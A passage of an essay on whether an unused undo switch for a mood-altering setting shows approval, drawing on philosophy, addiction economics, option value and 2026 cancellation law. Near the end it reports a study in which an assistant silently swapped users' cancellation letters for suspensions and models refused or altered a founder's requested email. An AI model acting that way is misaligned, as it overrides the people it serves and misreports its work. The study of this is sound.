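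Another of Parfit's arguments applies more directly to Mara. Suppose that he stays home to read *King Lear* instead of going to a party, and never regrets it. This doesn't show that he had the better evening, because he might never have regretted going to the party either. If a lack of regret proved that an evening was better, each evening would then be better than the other, which is a contradiction. Similarly, Mara might have refused the setting, gone on worrying, and never regretted her refusal.

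Parfit suggests comparing how glad the person would be in each case. If he would be very glad to have read *King Lear* and only mildly glad to have gone to the party, then reading would be the better evening. This comparison is sensible for evenings but does not work for interventions on mood, because a setting that made people very glad about everything would beat almost any life in an ordinary mood.

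In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster examined wants that shrink to fit what is available, as when the fox in the fable cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called such preferences *adaptive* and doubted that satisfying them should count for much when we judge how well a society serves its members. We could test the fox's preference by putting the grapes within reach. Mara's case differs because she could have restored her old mood at any time and does not want to.

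It may help to ask what a person wants to want. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished an unwilling addict, who wants the drug but wishes this desire did not move him to act, from a willing addict, who is happy to have the desire. *Higher-order desires*, which are desires about one's own desires, reveal the conflict in craving. The woman who stimulated herself all day was an unwilling addict when she begged others to limit her access.

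Mara has no such conflict, since she is content and glad to be so. But the setting could have produced her gladness as well as her contentment. We could ask whether she approves of being glad, but the setting may have affected that answer too. Asking about higher levels of desire helps only if there is some level the setting cannot affect.

The simplest rule based on higher-order desires ignores any desire that a person would prefer not to have. This rule fails for another reason. Parfit points out that someone in great pain would prefer not to have the desire to escape it. The rule would ignore that desire, so it would absurdly imply that the pain could not be bad for her.

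### Two economic models of addiction

Economists often infer what people prefer from what they buy, so an addict's repeated purchases are an awkward case for them. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, kept the inference. In their model, a person chooses how much of a good to consume, *c*, knowing that consumption builds up a stock of past use, *S*. The stock fades at a rate δ. A person is potentially addicted if consuming more now leads her to consume more later, which happens when

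(σ + 2δ) × α_cS > −α_SS

Here σ is the rate at which she discounts the future, and α_cS measures how much past use raises the value of using a little more now. The term on the right measures how quickly the effect of extra stock worsens as the stock grows. Past use makes the next dose more valuable but also raises its full price, which includes later harm. Addiction sets in when the value rises faster than the full price. People who care little about the future are more prone to harmful addictions, because future harm adds less to the full price they perceive.

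Becker and Murphy infer from continued use that continuing is the best plan open to the addict, given her past use. They acknowledge that addicts are often unhappy, but say they would be unhappier if someone stopped them from using. They compare a smoker who says she wants to quit but can't to a single person who says he wants to marry but can't, and argue that each will act once they find a way to make the long-term benefit sufficiently larger than the short-term loss.

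Their model can have a threshold stock, below which use declines to nothing and above which it climbs. Temporary stress, such as military service in Vietnam, can push a person above it. He then keeps using after the stress ends, although he would eventually have quit if the stress had never occurred. Continuing may be his best plan by then, but that does not show he is better off than if he had never been sent to Vietnam. So even on this account, Mara's unused switch would show at most that staying is best for her now.

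The evidence that addicts look ahead is fairly good. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per person was 34 per cent lower eleven years after the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking, in 1964. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* describes earlier statistical support for the rational model of addiction as very fragile, but its own test, on monthly data, found that smoking fell after American states announced tax rises and before the rises took effect. Yet a smoker can plan for a tax rise and still smoke more than she would like. The same paper notes that the distinction between planning ahead and smoking only as much as one wants matters for policy, because the rational model implies that governments should regulate addictive goods only for the harm they do to other people.

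Bernheim and Rangel reject inferring from people's drug use that they prefer to use. Their *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004) assumes that addicts often use by mistake, that past use sensitises them to cues that trigger these mistakes, and that they understand this weakness and try to manage it. A blog summary, *Bernheim and Rangel (2004) on Cues and Addiction* (2015), explains that a cue can put people into a "hot" mode, in which they take the drug whatever their preferences. Bernheim and Rangel's *From neuroscience to public policy* (2005) describes drug use as sometimes rational and sometimes triggered by a cue, so an observer who sees only that someone has used a drug cannot tell which it was.

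The models also differ in how they explain attempts to quit. Becker and Murphy expect many smokers to go to a clinic and fail, because they see these smokers as searching for an easier way to stop. In Bernheim and Rangel's account, a smoker who goes to a clinic may be trying to protect herself from her own future mistakes. The evidence on craving described earlier, including the cocaine users who pressed a button they called worthless, fits Bernheim and Rangel's account better.

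Neither model fits Mara, because both assume that a person's underlying preferences stay the same. Becker and Murphy say so explicitly, and Bernheim and Rangel specify in an early draft, *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain* (2002), that cues change how the brain represents a decision but not the underlying preferences. We can therefore judge an addict's mistakes in their model against his own preferences. Mara's setting may have changed her preferences, and she makes no mistake in acting on the ones she has now.

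### Contentment as evidence, and bias towards the status quo

Mara's contentment still matters. On hedonistic theories, which hold that a person's life goes best when it is happiest, her good mood is itself the benefit, whether or not the unused switch shows that she approves. On what Parfit calls objective list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they want them. His examples include knowledge and being a good parent, and a close tie with a sister might also belong on the list. Someone who holds such a theory would want to know about more of Mara's life than her mood.

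Her first hesitation might also have been a mistake, because people tend to prefer whatever they already have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of Californian electricity customers, some with a reliable supply and some with a much less reliable one. The customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those with the reliable supply, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it, and 5.7 per cent preferred the cheaper service that the other group had. Of those with the less reliable supply, 58.3 per cent chose to keep it, and 5.8 per cent preferred the reliable one.

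Bostrom and Ord propose a check for this bias. When people think changing some quantity would have bad results overall, we should ask them whether changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad. If they say yes, they owe an explanation of why the present level is best. Bostrom and Ord devised the test for arguments about raising human intelligence, but we can also apply it to worry. Before Mara had the setting, she would certainly have refused one that made her worry more. If she had also refused to worry less, we could have asked why her existing amount of worry, which she never chose, was the right amount.

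She could admit that her present level of worry was probably not ideal and still be more careful about lowering it than about raising it, because a mistake in lowering it could be harder to correct. If a setting made her worry more, she would soon want to undo it, but one that ended her worry might leave her with no wish to. This is a better answer than saying that worry evolved to protect people. Bostrom and Ord point out that people now live in very different conditions, and that natural selection favours reproduction, which is not the same as a good life.

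We can also adapt Bostrom and Ord's stronger version, the *double reversal test*. An illness is about to double Mara's worry, and she takes a permanent treatment that halves it, so she worries as much as before. Years later the illness clears up, and if she does nothing, she will worry half as much as she used to. It would be strange for her to look for a way to restore the other half, and if she wouldn't, she has some reason to accept a treatment that halves her worry even without the illness. The illness and the treatment have cancelled each other out, so she makes this judgement in her ordinary mood and not because she feels better.

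That is a good argument for a moderate reduction, but it is weaker for Mara's setting, which ends her worry altogether. Bostrom and Ord concede that their basic test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes. The bias would also favour keeping the setting once Mara has lived with it for a year, because it would then be her status quo. She would tend to keep it even if it had not affected her judgement.

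### When non-use does carry information

An unused undo option is evidence of approval when someone who did not endorse the change would probably have undone it. The person must know about the option, believe that the choice is hers and be able to bear the consequences of undoing the change. She must also have recently considered whether to undo it, as subscribers reconsider a subscription when their cards expire. Mara meets all these conditions, or would if someone reminded her about the switch.

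She may no longer be bothered when things go badly, in which case her silence about the setting is very weak evidence that she approves of it. Other people could look for signs that she can still be dissatisfied, such as complaining about her landlord, being upset by a friend's illness or returning a coat that didn't fit. Her silence is stronger evidence if she has done these things than if nothing has troubled her for two years.

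Mara's original agreement may be better evidence that she approves than anything she has done since. Hume thought the truest tacit consent came from a foreigner who settles in a country whose ruler and laws he already knows, because he decides before he has become accustomed to the government. Mara also agreed in her old mood, after a truthful description of the setting, although nobody could have told her about the distance from her sister. A choice made with the setting switched off would have some of the same merit.

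Designers could measure the missing quantity by studying many users. Before starting, each user would write down what would make her want to stop, such as losing touch with her family. After two years, someone not using the setting would check which users' lives matched their own descriptions, and compare the share who had switched off in that group with the share among the other users. If 70 per cent of the people whose lives matched had switched off, and 2 per cent of the others, leaving the setting on would be as strong a sign that things had gone well as in the first Bayesian example. If the figures were 10 per cent and 2 per cent, one person's leaving it on would raise the probability that things had gone well for her from 0.50 to only 0.52.

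## What it is worth to keep the choice open

The fact that Mara hasn't used her switch is poor evidence that she approves of her setting, but having the switch might still have been worth something to her when she accepted the offer. Being able to reverse a choice lets a person take a risk and back out if it goes badly. Economists developed a method for valuing that freedom in debates about dams and forests. We can use their method to work out how much of the switch's value Mara loses if the setting removes her motive to use it.

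### Dams and forests

*Mining and Quasi-Option Value* (Costello and Kolstad, 2015) traces the idea partly to a proposal to dam the Snake River in Idaho. Cost-benefit analysis suggested that the dam would bring a net gain on average, even allowing for uncertainty. The dam would also have destroyed a wild river for centuries, but the permanence of the loss seemed not to affect the result. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) identified the value of keeping the choice open, which the analysis had left out. Henry used the example of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they are not risk-averse.

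Suppose a planner can fell a forest now or decide next year, by which time biologists will know whether it contains anything valuable. If she waits, she can keep the forest if it does and fell it if it doesn't. If she compares averages today, she ignores the fact that she will be able to choose later with better information. The *quasi-option value* is the expected gain from information that arrives while an irreversible choice is still open:

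quasi-option value = E[max(keep, fell)] − max(E[keep], E[fell])

Here "keep" and "fell" are the benefits of each choice from next year on, and E means the average over everything the biologists might find. The first term is the average result if she learns the facts and then picks the better choice. The second is the result if she has to pick on the averages alone. The first is never smaller than the second, because she can ignore what she learns. But according to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved.

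In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) work through a partly hypothetical case. A wild relative of maize grows in a remote mountain range in Jalisco, Mexico, and unlike ordinary maize it is perennial. Breeders might use it to produce a cheaper crop, but only if nobody develops the land first. Fisher and Hanemann assume a 25 per cent chance that preserving the land brings this benefit. The expected future benefits are $3.111 billion for development and $0.763 billion for preservation, so a planner who ignored the chance of learning more would develop the land for any present gain. The option value is $0.328 billion, and development should go ahead now only if its present benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that.

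There are few real estimates of what keeping a choice open is worth. The OECD chapter describes a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, in which the compensation they wanted for committing now instead of waiting a year to learn more exceeded 75 per cent of their average willingness to pay. It also describes a study of forests in Costa Rica, where quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right.

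### Mara's offer over two years

Suppose the setting would run for two years and has a 0.6 probability of suiting Mara. By the standards she holds before she starts, each year in it is worth +10 to her if it suits her and −12 if it does not, while a year of her ordinary life is worth 0. She will know whether it suits her at the end of the first year.

If she could never undo the setting, each year would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 on average, or 2.4 over the two years. This is more than zero, so she would accept on a simple cost-benefit analysis. If she can instead wait a year and learn from other users whether it would suit her, she gains nothing in the first year and starts in the second only if the news is good. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is more than 2.4, so she should wait.

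We can measure the benefit of waiting in two ways, which economists have often confused. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, clarified that quasi-option value is the value of information, assuming the person has already decided to wait. If Mara waited and learned nothing, she would still start in the second year, for an expected value of 1.2. Learning raises this to 6, so the quasi-option value is 4.8.

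Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who wrote about business investment, measured how much better off someone is for being able to postpone a decision at all. If Mara had to decide now or never, the offer would be worth 2.4. If she can wait, it is worth 6, so the option to wait is worth 3.6. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) argued that the two measures were equivalent, but *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* (Mensink and Requate 2005) found flaws in the proof. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) sets out the general relation between the measures. In Mara's case they differ by 1.2, the expected first-year gain that she gives up by waiting.

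If she has a switch and will certainly use it if the setting turns out badly, starting now is worth 7.2, with 1.2 from the first year and 6 from the second. The switch adds 4.8, the same as the quasi-option value, because, like waiting, it spares her a 0.4 chance of losing 12 in the second year. This is the strongest form of the case for reversibility, because she can act on the information without giving up the first year to wait for it.

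But she may not use the switch. Let *m* be the probability that, if the setting turns out badly, she will still be moved to undo it. Then

value of starting now = 2.4 + 4.8*m*

At *m* = 0, this is 2.4, the same value the setting would have with no switch. Mara would be in the position of the Snake River planners, who could never have restored their valley, even though her switch works perfectly.

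Starting now is better than waiting only if 2.4 + 4.8*m* > 6, that is, if *m* > 0.75. A rule for firms in Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) leads to the same answer. It says that a firm should invest now only if deferring would cost more than the information gained by waiting is worth. Mara loses 1.2 by deferring. Waiting protects her from the losses she would fail to undo, and that protection is worth 4.8 × (1 − *m*), which is less than 1.2 when *m* > 0.75.

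Designers could estimate *m* from the follow-up study of users proposed earlier. If 70 per cent of those whose lives have gone badly by their own original standards have switched off, *m* is 0.7 and starting now is worth 5.76, slightly less than waiting. If only 10 per cent have, it is worth 2.88. (Some people also switch off when things are going well. If 2 per cent of them do, that costs another 0.12.)

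Mara may have no such figures, but the value rises in a straight line with *m*, so she needs only an estimate of its average. If she thinks the setting is equally likely to leave her judgement almost intact, with *m* at 0.9, or ruin it, with *m* at 0.1, she can use 0.5. Starting now is then worth 4.8, so she should wait.

A longer future makes the test much stricter. Suppose the setting would run for eleven years, and a motive missing after the first year never comes back. If Mara waits, she still gives up only one year's expected gain, but if she fails to undo a bad change, she now lives with it for ten more years. Starting at once is better only if *m* exceeds 0.975. An offer of permanent contentment must therefore be far more reliably reversible than an offer of two contented years.

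### When going back hurts

Now suppose that going back costs *c*, on the same scale as the other figures. If the setting turns out badly and Mara undoes it, she loses *c* in the second year instead of 12, so the undo option is worth

0.4*m*(12 − *c*)

while *c* is below 12. Above that, returning would harm her more than staying, and the option is worth nothing however clearly she sees that the setting was a mistake. The table adds the 2.4 that the setting is worth without a switch. Waiting is worth 6 in every case.

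| Chance that she would act (*m*) | Starting now, *c* = 0 | Starting now, *c* = 2 | Starting now, *c* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| 0.75 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Once *c* reaches 3, starting now is never better than waiting, even if Mara is certain to act. Someone who expects a painful return is also less likely to attempt it, so a rise in *c* will often lower *m* too, which further reduces the option's value.

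Because *c* may rise with time, as the body or the person's life adjusts to the change, an option worth having in the first month can be worthless by the fifth year. The option is worth more when more time remains. If Mara would otherwise face ten more bad years, escaping them would be worthwhile at any *c* up to 120, but she would have to judge those years by her earlier standards to see this.

### When waiting teaches nothing

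Mara can learn from other users only if their experience is evidence about her own. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) distinguishes *independent learning*, in which information arrives whether or not anyone acts, from *dependent learning*, in which it comes only from acting. Biologists can study a forest's plants without felling it, but an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells off the California coast to find out whether there is enough oil there. If people can learn only by acting, the case for some action is stronger.

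Researchers could answer one of Mara's questions, whether users lose touch with their families, by following users for some years. But perhaps nobody can know what living without worry would be like for her, or whether she would still be funny or careful at her job, until she tries it.

If waiting would teach her nothing, it is worth only 1.2, the expected value of starting in the second year instead of the first. Starting at once is then better at any value of *m*. At *m* = 0, she should start because the odds favour her, not because of what she would learn, since she would not act on it.

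Suppose the odds were even. An average year would then be worth −1 and starting now would be worth −2 + 6*m*, so she should refuse unless *m* exceeds one third. At these odds the offer is attractive only because she can undo it. If she is wrong about her future motives, the promise of reversibility will have led her to accept an offer she should have refused. Advertising an intervention as reversible will appeal especially to people in this position, since people with better odds need the reassurance less.

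Most evidence from other users will fall between perfect and useless. If the original odds hold and a year's reports would have an 80 per cent chance of correctly predicting whether the setting suited Mara, waiting is worth 3.84, and starting now becomes better once *m* exceeds 0.3. The reports would have to describe users' lives as well as their satisfaction. Some people also have to go first, and they take a risk that benefits everyone who waits.

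These calculations treat the setting as all or nothing. Hanemann warns that some results about option value need to be modified when a developer can choose among many levels of development, and Mara might likewise start with a weak setting. Fisher and Hanemann point out that the right amount of development then depends on how much is needed to produce the information. A single well may be enough. But even a weak setting might make Mara fonder of the setting, whereas drilling a well does not change how much the geologists want oil.

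### Standards that change between the two years

Every figure so far uses the standards Mara has before she starts. The classical model does not have to specify whose standards it uses, because its planner has the same aims in both periods and only her information changes. Mara's aims may change too. Suppose the setting ends her friendship with her sister. She would once have scored each year after that at −12, but she no longer minds the loss and now scores each one at +10. By her new standards, the setting is worth 20 whether or not it suited her before, and using the switch would be a mistake.

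Economists have allowed for some changes in people's preferences. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) values natural assets when future preferences are uncertain, and finds that this uncertainty can be a powerful reason to conserve them. But felling a forest might itself change those preferences, since people who grow up without one may not miss it.

The more general treatment comes from Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*. He considers someone who chooses between sets of options now and will pick one item from her chosen set later. Imagine booking a restaurant for next week. One restaurant serves only fish, another only lamb, and a third serves both. If you knew which you would want, the third could be no better than whichever of the others served it. People may nevertheless prefer the third to each of the others, because they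 don't know what they will feel like eating. Under Kreps's conditions, such a person behaves as if she valued a set *A* by the formula

V(*A*) = Σₛ max U(*a*, *s*)

where *s* is a possible future taste and the maximum is over the items *a* in the set. For each taste she might turn out to have, she takes the score of the item that this taste would favour, and then she adds up the scores.

Mara's switch gives her the set {on, off} instead of {on}. The larger set is worth more to her if she might come to prefer "off", but the two are worth the same if the setting guarantees that she will prefer "on". A switch nobody will want to use is therefore also worth nothing under Kreps's approach, which doesn't require her standards to stay fixed.

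The formula does not settle whether Mara has lost anything. It values the options by whatever taste she has later, so if she ends up content with "on", she has the best item in her set. By her earlier standards, she may have lost 12 that year. Kreps also treats future tastes like next week's appetite, as independent of what the person picks, whereas turning the setting on is what makes Mara prefer it.

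A smaller set of options also can never be better in Kreps's model, though people sometimes want one. A dieter, for example, may prefer a restaurant with no desserts. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends the model to people who prefer commitment in some circumstances. With that extension, we could describe a Mara who, before starting, wants to remove "on" from her later options if the setting turns out badly, but we could not determine whether the later Mara should have to accept the earlier decision.

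### The price of waiting

Mara loses an expected 1.2 by waiting, which is small compared with the value of what she could learn. Someone in severe distress would lose much more. Suppose success is worth *G* a year to a patient with depression, and the probabilities and possible loss stay the same. Over two years, starting an irreversible treatment now is worth 2 × (0.6*G* − 4.8), and waiting for perfect information is worth 0.6*G*. Starting now is better whenever *G* exceeds 16. If *G* is 40, starting now is worth 38.4 and waiting is worth 24, so the patient should start at once even if she will never want to undo the treatment.

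The threshold rises if a bad result would last longer. Over eleven years, *G* would have to exceed 88 to justify starting an irreversible treatment without waiting a year for perfect information. Few patients can expect information that good, and the case for waiting is weaker if they would learn less.

The patient who waits cannot get the year back. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time is linear. The OECD chapter makes a related point about climate policy, where delay avoids spending that may prove unnecessary but allows damage to build up. Severe depression can also end in suicide, which removes every later option. If a rule made everyone wait a year, Mara would worry for another year, but some patients could die while waiting.

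## Cooling-off periods and easy cancellation

A *cooling-off period* is a fixed time before or after a commitment in which a person can withdraw without penalty. Lawmakers usually set it at a few days or weeks, and seldom as long as a year. They chose these lengths with loans, gym contracts and delivered goods in mind, not changes of mood. A period before the commitment would protect Mara very differently from one after it.

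A *waiting period* comes before the commitment. In France, a cosmetic surgeon must wait at least fifteen days after giving a patient a detailed quotation before operating. The delay protects the patient from sales pressure and from deciding because of a bad week. A *right of withdrawal* comes after the commitment and lets a person cancel it. It mainly makes up for missing information, since someone who orders a coat online can't try it on first. Legislators also give it to people who sign a contract on their own doorstep, because they may have felt pressured.

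An *easy-exit rule* requires companies to make leaving as easy as joining, however long ago the customer joined. It is meant to stop them from obstructing customers with hidden cancellation pages and telephone queues.

Mara's assistant did not pressure her or hide the switch, but she lacked information, because nobody could tell her in advance that she would lose touch with her sister. A right of withdrawal, which seems like the natural remedy, may not help her because she would have to exercise it after the setting had changed her mood.

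### The law in late 2026

A consumer in the European Union who buys online generally has 14 days to withdraw without giving a reason. The period starts on delivery for goods and on the contract date for services. Since 19 June 2026, EU law has required sellers to provide an online withdrawal function. Heywood's *EU withdrawal buttons required for consumer online contracts from June 19 2026* describes two steps, in which the customer withdraws and then confirms. According to ECC-Net's *New law makes it easier to cancel online purchases* (2026), customers must be able to withdraw on the website or app where they made the purchase.

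The EU's requirement for an online withdrawal button came in a directive on financial services, but Edwin Coe's *The EU’s new withdrawal button* explains that it covers every online contract with a statutory right of withdrawal. Hogan Lovells' *EU consumer protection law update* notes that Germany proposed it after trying a similar button at home for cancelling contracts. Member states have to write the rule into national law, and not all did so in time. According to Van Bael & Bellis' *The online withdrawal button* (2026), France, Germany and Italy had finished by June, but Belgium had not. The button makes the 14-day right of withdrawal easier to use but doesn't extend it, so it doesn't help a customer who changes her mind after that.

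In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule in October 2024. It would have required companies to make cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up, and to let customers cancel through the same medium they had used to join. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in July 2025, shortly before those requirements were due to take effect. The court objected mainly on procedural grounds, because the FTC had not carried out a preliminary regulatory analysis (Mondaq, *FTC Seeks Comment On Updates To Negative Option Marketing Rule*, 2026).

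The ruling brought back a rule from 1973 that covers only plans in which a seller announces each shipment and sends it unless the customer declines, as some book clubs do. Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking With New Questions, New Branding* (2026) reports that the FTC chose not to appeal and restarted its rulemaking in March 2026. In its notice, *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026), the FTC asks the public whether the 1973 rule needs amending. By September the FTC had announced neither a replacement nor a timetable.

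In the meantime, a US federal statute still requires online sellers to provide a "simple" way to stop recurring charges, and about 30 states have their own rules. Mondaq's *New York City's Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026) describes the first municipal rule, in force since 1 October, which forbids companies from obscuring cancellation instructions or hanging up on customers who call. Complaints to the FTC about such subscriptions rose from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025. Regulators can learn about obstruction from these complaints because obstructed customers are annoyed, but Mara would not complain.

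The United Kingdom has passed broader rules but not yet brought them into force. A 2024 Act will require companies to send reminders, make it straightforward to leave, and let people who joined online leave online. The UK government's *Government response to consultation on the implementation of the new subscription contracts* adds a 14-day cooling-off period each time a trial, or a contract of a year or more, renews automatically. Customers can't waive this right, according to Reed Smith's *Enforcement delay and waiver dismay*, and they get a proportionate refund. The government rejected the industry's warning that people would "binge and cancel". TLT's *DMCC Act subscription contracts regime brought forward by the PM* reports that in August 2026 the government moved the start date from spring 2027 to January 2027. Subscription Insider's *UK Accelerates Subscription Rules to January 2027,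 Shortening Compliance Runway* (2026) notes that ministers still had to issue the detailed regulations.

The British right to cancel at each renewal improves on a single cooling-off period at the start, because by renewal the customer knows what the service is like. That works well for a streaming service, but Mara would again be deciding with her setting on.

### China's rules for AI companions

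China regulates a service closer to Mara's. Its Interim Measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, as Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) confirms. They apply to AI that imitates a human personality and offers continuing emotional interaction, such as companionship or emotional support. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that they exclude work assistants, customer service and teaching tools that don't provide such interaction.

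Article 19 of the Measures requires providers to offer users a convenient way to exit. When a user asks to leave, by a button, a spoken command or a keyword, the provider must stop the service promptly and must not continue the conversation to keep the user there. The wording suggests that the article covers ending a session, not cancelling a paid subscription. It creates no cooling-off period.

Article 18 requires providers to act even if the user hasn't asked them to. If a provider finds that a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, it must prominently remind her that a machine is producing the replies. It must also prompt users to watch their time after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins describe the two-hour prompt as applying to users who show signs of dependence, but in the law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026),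 it applies to everyone.

Article 18 is the more interesting provision because it makes someone else responsible for noticing a problem, but the remedy is only a reminder. That might help a user who has lost track of time or half forgotten that her companion is a program. Mara knows what her setting is and how long it has been on, so she would learn nothing from a reminder. The Measures also forbid providers from making addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal. This could do more for people like her because it applies before they lose the wish to leave. Where other laws set no penalty, authorities can fine providers up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) and, in serious cases, order them to stop the service.

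### Why people keep what they could return

There is little direct evidence on how often people use a right of withdrawal. In *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, Jeff Sovern (2014) surveyed sellers who had to offer one and found that few of their customers ever cancelled. Sellers' accounts are a rough measure, and low use could mean that most customers were satisfied. Online clothes shoppers, by contrast, return a lot. Many order two sizes intending to keep one, and they can tell within a minute which fits.

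Merely owning something seems to make people less willing to return it. In *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, the economist Jack Knetsch (1989) gave some students a mug and others a bar of chocolate, then offered each group a swap. In the mug group, 89 per cent kept the mug, and in the chocolate group, 90 per cent kept the chocolate. When a third group chose between the two, 56 per cent took the mug. The usual explanation is *loss aversion*, meaning that losing something feels worse than gaining it feels good.

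Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler (2007) later made this reluctance to trade largely disappear by changing the procedure, for example by removing hints that the experimenter had chosen an especially valuable gift, so the size of the effect depends on the circumstances. But a review of return policies by Narayan Janakiraman, Holly Syrdal and Ryan Freling (2016) found that longer deadlines were associated with fewer returns. Customers may grow attached to the goods, or put off returning them and then forget.

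That finding matters because the obvious way to strengthen a right of withdrawal is to extend the withdrawal period. But Mara's difficulty goes beyond inertia, because she may have lost the standards by which she would have found fault with her setting. A student who kept a mug out of inertia could still have said that it was ugly.

### Cancelling through an AI assistant

Someone who decides to leave may ask an AI assistant to handle it. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) tested how the assistant's response affects what the person does next. In an online experiment in July 2026, 360 participants in the United States each managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup. They chose their three strongest reasons for supporting the company and worked with an AI assistant on a letter recommending it to six potential investors. Sixteen days later in the story, the lead investor withdrew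 $6,000. All the participants then chose to withdraw completely, signed a statement giving a reason, and told the assistant to prepare a cancellation letter.

Yang wrote all of the assistant's replies in advance, so no AI model was running, and randomly assigned participants to one of six groups. In one group, the assistant complied. In three groups, it reopened the decision before drafting anything. It quoted the participant's own best reason for investing in one of these, questioned the decision without mentioning the participant's history in another, and openly resisted in the third. In another group, it asked whether the participant wanted to hear its view or go ahead.

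In the last group it substituted its own draft, a letter that suspended the investment instead of cancelling it. The participants could read the whole letter but were not told that it differed from their request. They could send it, ask for changes or hold it back, but not edit it themselves. Anyone who asked for a letter that actually announced the exit received one.

| Assistant's response | People | Sent a cancellation | Sent a suspension | Sent nothing | Finally preferred suspension |
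|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complied | 60 | 88.3% | 0% | 11.7% | 43.3% |
| Quoted the person's own reason | 62 | 46.8% | 0% | 53.2% | 64.5% |
| Questioned the decision | 60 | 55.0% | 0% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Asked permission to advise | 61 | 60.7% | 0% | 39.3% | 57.4% |
| Openly resisted | 57 | 59.6% | 0% | 40.4% | 59.6% |
| Substituted its own draft | 60 | 11.7% | 75.0% | 13.3% | 70.0% |

At the end, participants said whether they wanted to cancel the investment or only suspend it until more funding arrived. Of the 60 people whose assistant had complied, 26 (43.3 per cent) had gone back from cancellation to suspension, compared with 42 of the 60 (70.0 per cent) whose assistant had substituted its own draft. With groups of this size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 44 percentage points. The other groups fall in between and are too small and too similar to rank.

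Although the compliant assistant did nothing to change anyone's mind, at least 19 of its 60 participants must have sent the cancellation and then said that they preferred suspension. Many people's wish to leave was fragile even without interference. This may be partly because the money was imaginary and the decision was scripted.

Substitution had a much larger effect on what people did than on what they said they wanted. Only seven of the 60 sent a real cancellation, and 45 sent the assistant's suspension letter. Eleven of those 45 said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. Participants rated this assistant no more inclined to question their decision than the one that complied. Yang asked about intentions only after participants had sent the letter, so we can't tell whether they failed to notice the change or noticed and accepted it.

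Yang also left out 125 people who took part during a technical problem with the platform, but including them barely changed the main results on sending. The experiment used one fictional investment, and people might read a letter about their own savings more carefully. But real models can behave like the scripted assistant. In a separate test, six models helped a simulated founder consider taking a company public. The founder decided to keep it private and asked for an email to tell the board. In 36 of 90 runs, the model wrote an email that announced a pause, a delay or a plan to go public later. In another 45, it withheld the email or refused to write it.

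An easy-exit rule based on counting clicks would not detect substitution, which takes no more steps than a real cancellation. A better rule would require checking whether what the customer asked to end has ended.

When the assistant asked permission before advising, only 60.7 per cent of participants sent their letter, about as many as when it openly resisted, even though asking seems considerate. Some may have reconsidered for good reasons, and others may have stopped before the end. Either way, a pause before leaving reduces the number who leave. If a pause is necessary, putting it before people enter would be less likely to trap them.

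### When the clock starts

Suppose Mara has 14 days to withdraw, starting when the setting comes on. She feels better that evening and is content for the rest of the period, so she lets the deadline pass. She has not yet grown distant from her sister. A two-year period would be long enough for that to happen, but she would be just as untroubled when it did.

The same rule works for a coat because the buyer learns about the coat during the cooling-off period while her taste in coats stays the same. Starting the period at delivery gives her the most useful information while she can still cancel. If the delivery also changes what she cares about, the period starts when her judgement becomes less reliable.

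A cooling-off period would be more useful for self-entrenching interventions that act slowly. If a drug produced craving only after months of use, someone who disliked it in the first fortnight could withdraw before the craving developed, when going back would also be easiest. A right of withdrawal fails most completely when an intervention works quickly, as the Brisbane man's stimulation appeared to.

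European law contains a simple way round the problem, though legislators devised it for other reasons. For a service, the 14 days start when the customer makes the contract, and the seller may begin work during that time only if she expressly asks. If Mara made no such request, her fortnight would pass with the setting off, and the right of withdrawal would act as a waiting period. If she asked for an immediate start, the same fortnight would pass with the setting on. (The directive doesn't cover healthcare, so a setting that counted as medical treatment would need rules of its own.)

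Another limit of easy cancellation is that it helps only people who want to leave. Suppose 1,000 people are worse off with a subscription and 700 of them want to leave, but half of those give up because cancelling is awkward. A simple button lets those 350 people leave. Now suppose 1,000 people are worse off with a setting like Mara's, but only 30 want to leave, and half of those give up too. The same button lets 15 people leave. Both groups deserve the button, but in the second, 970 people remain in a state that harms them because they never look for it. Reminders can help inattentive customers like those in the subscription study, but Mara could receive one every morning and still decline to leave.

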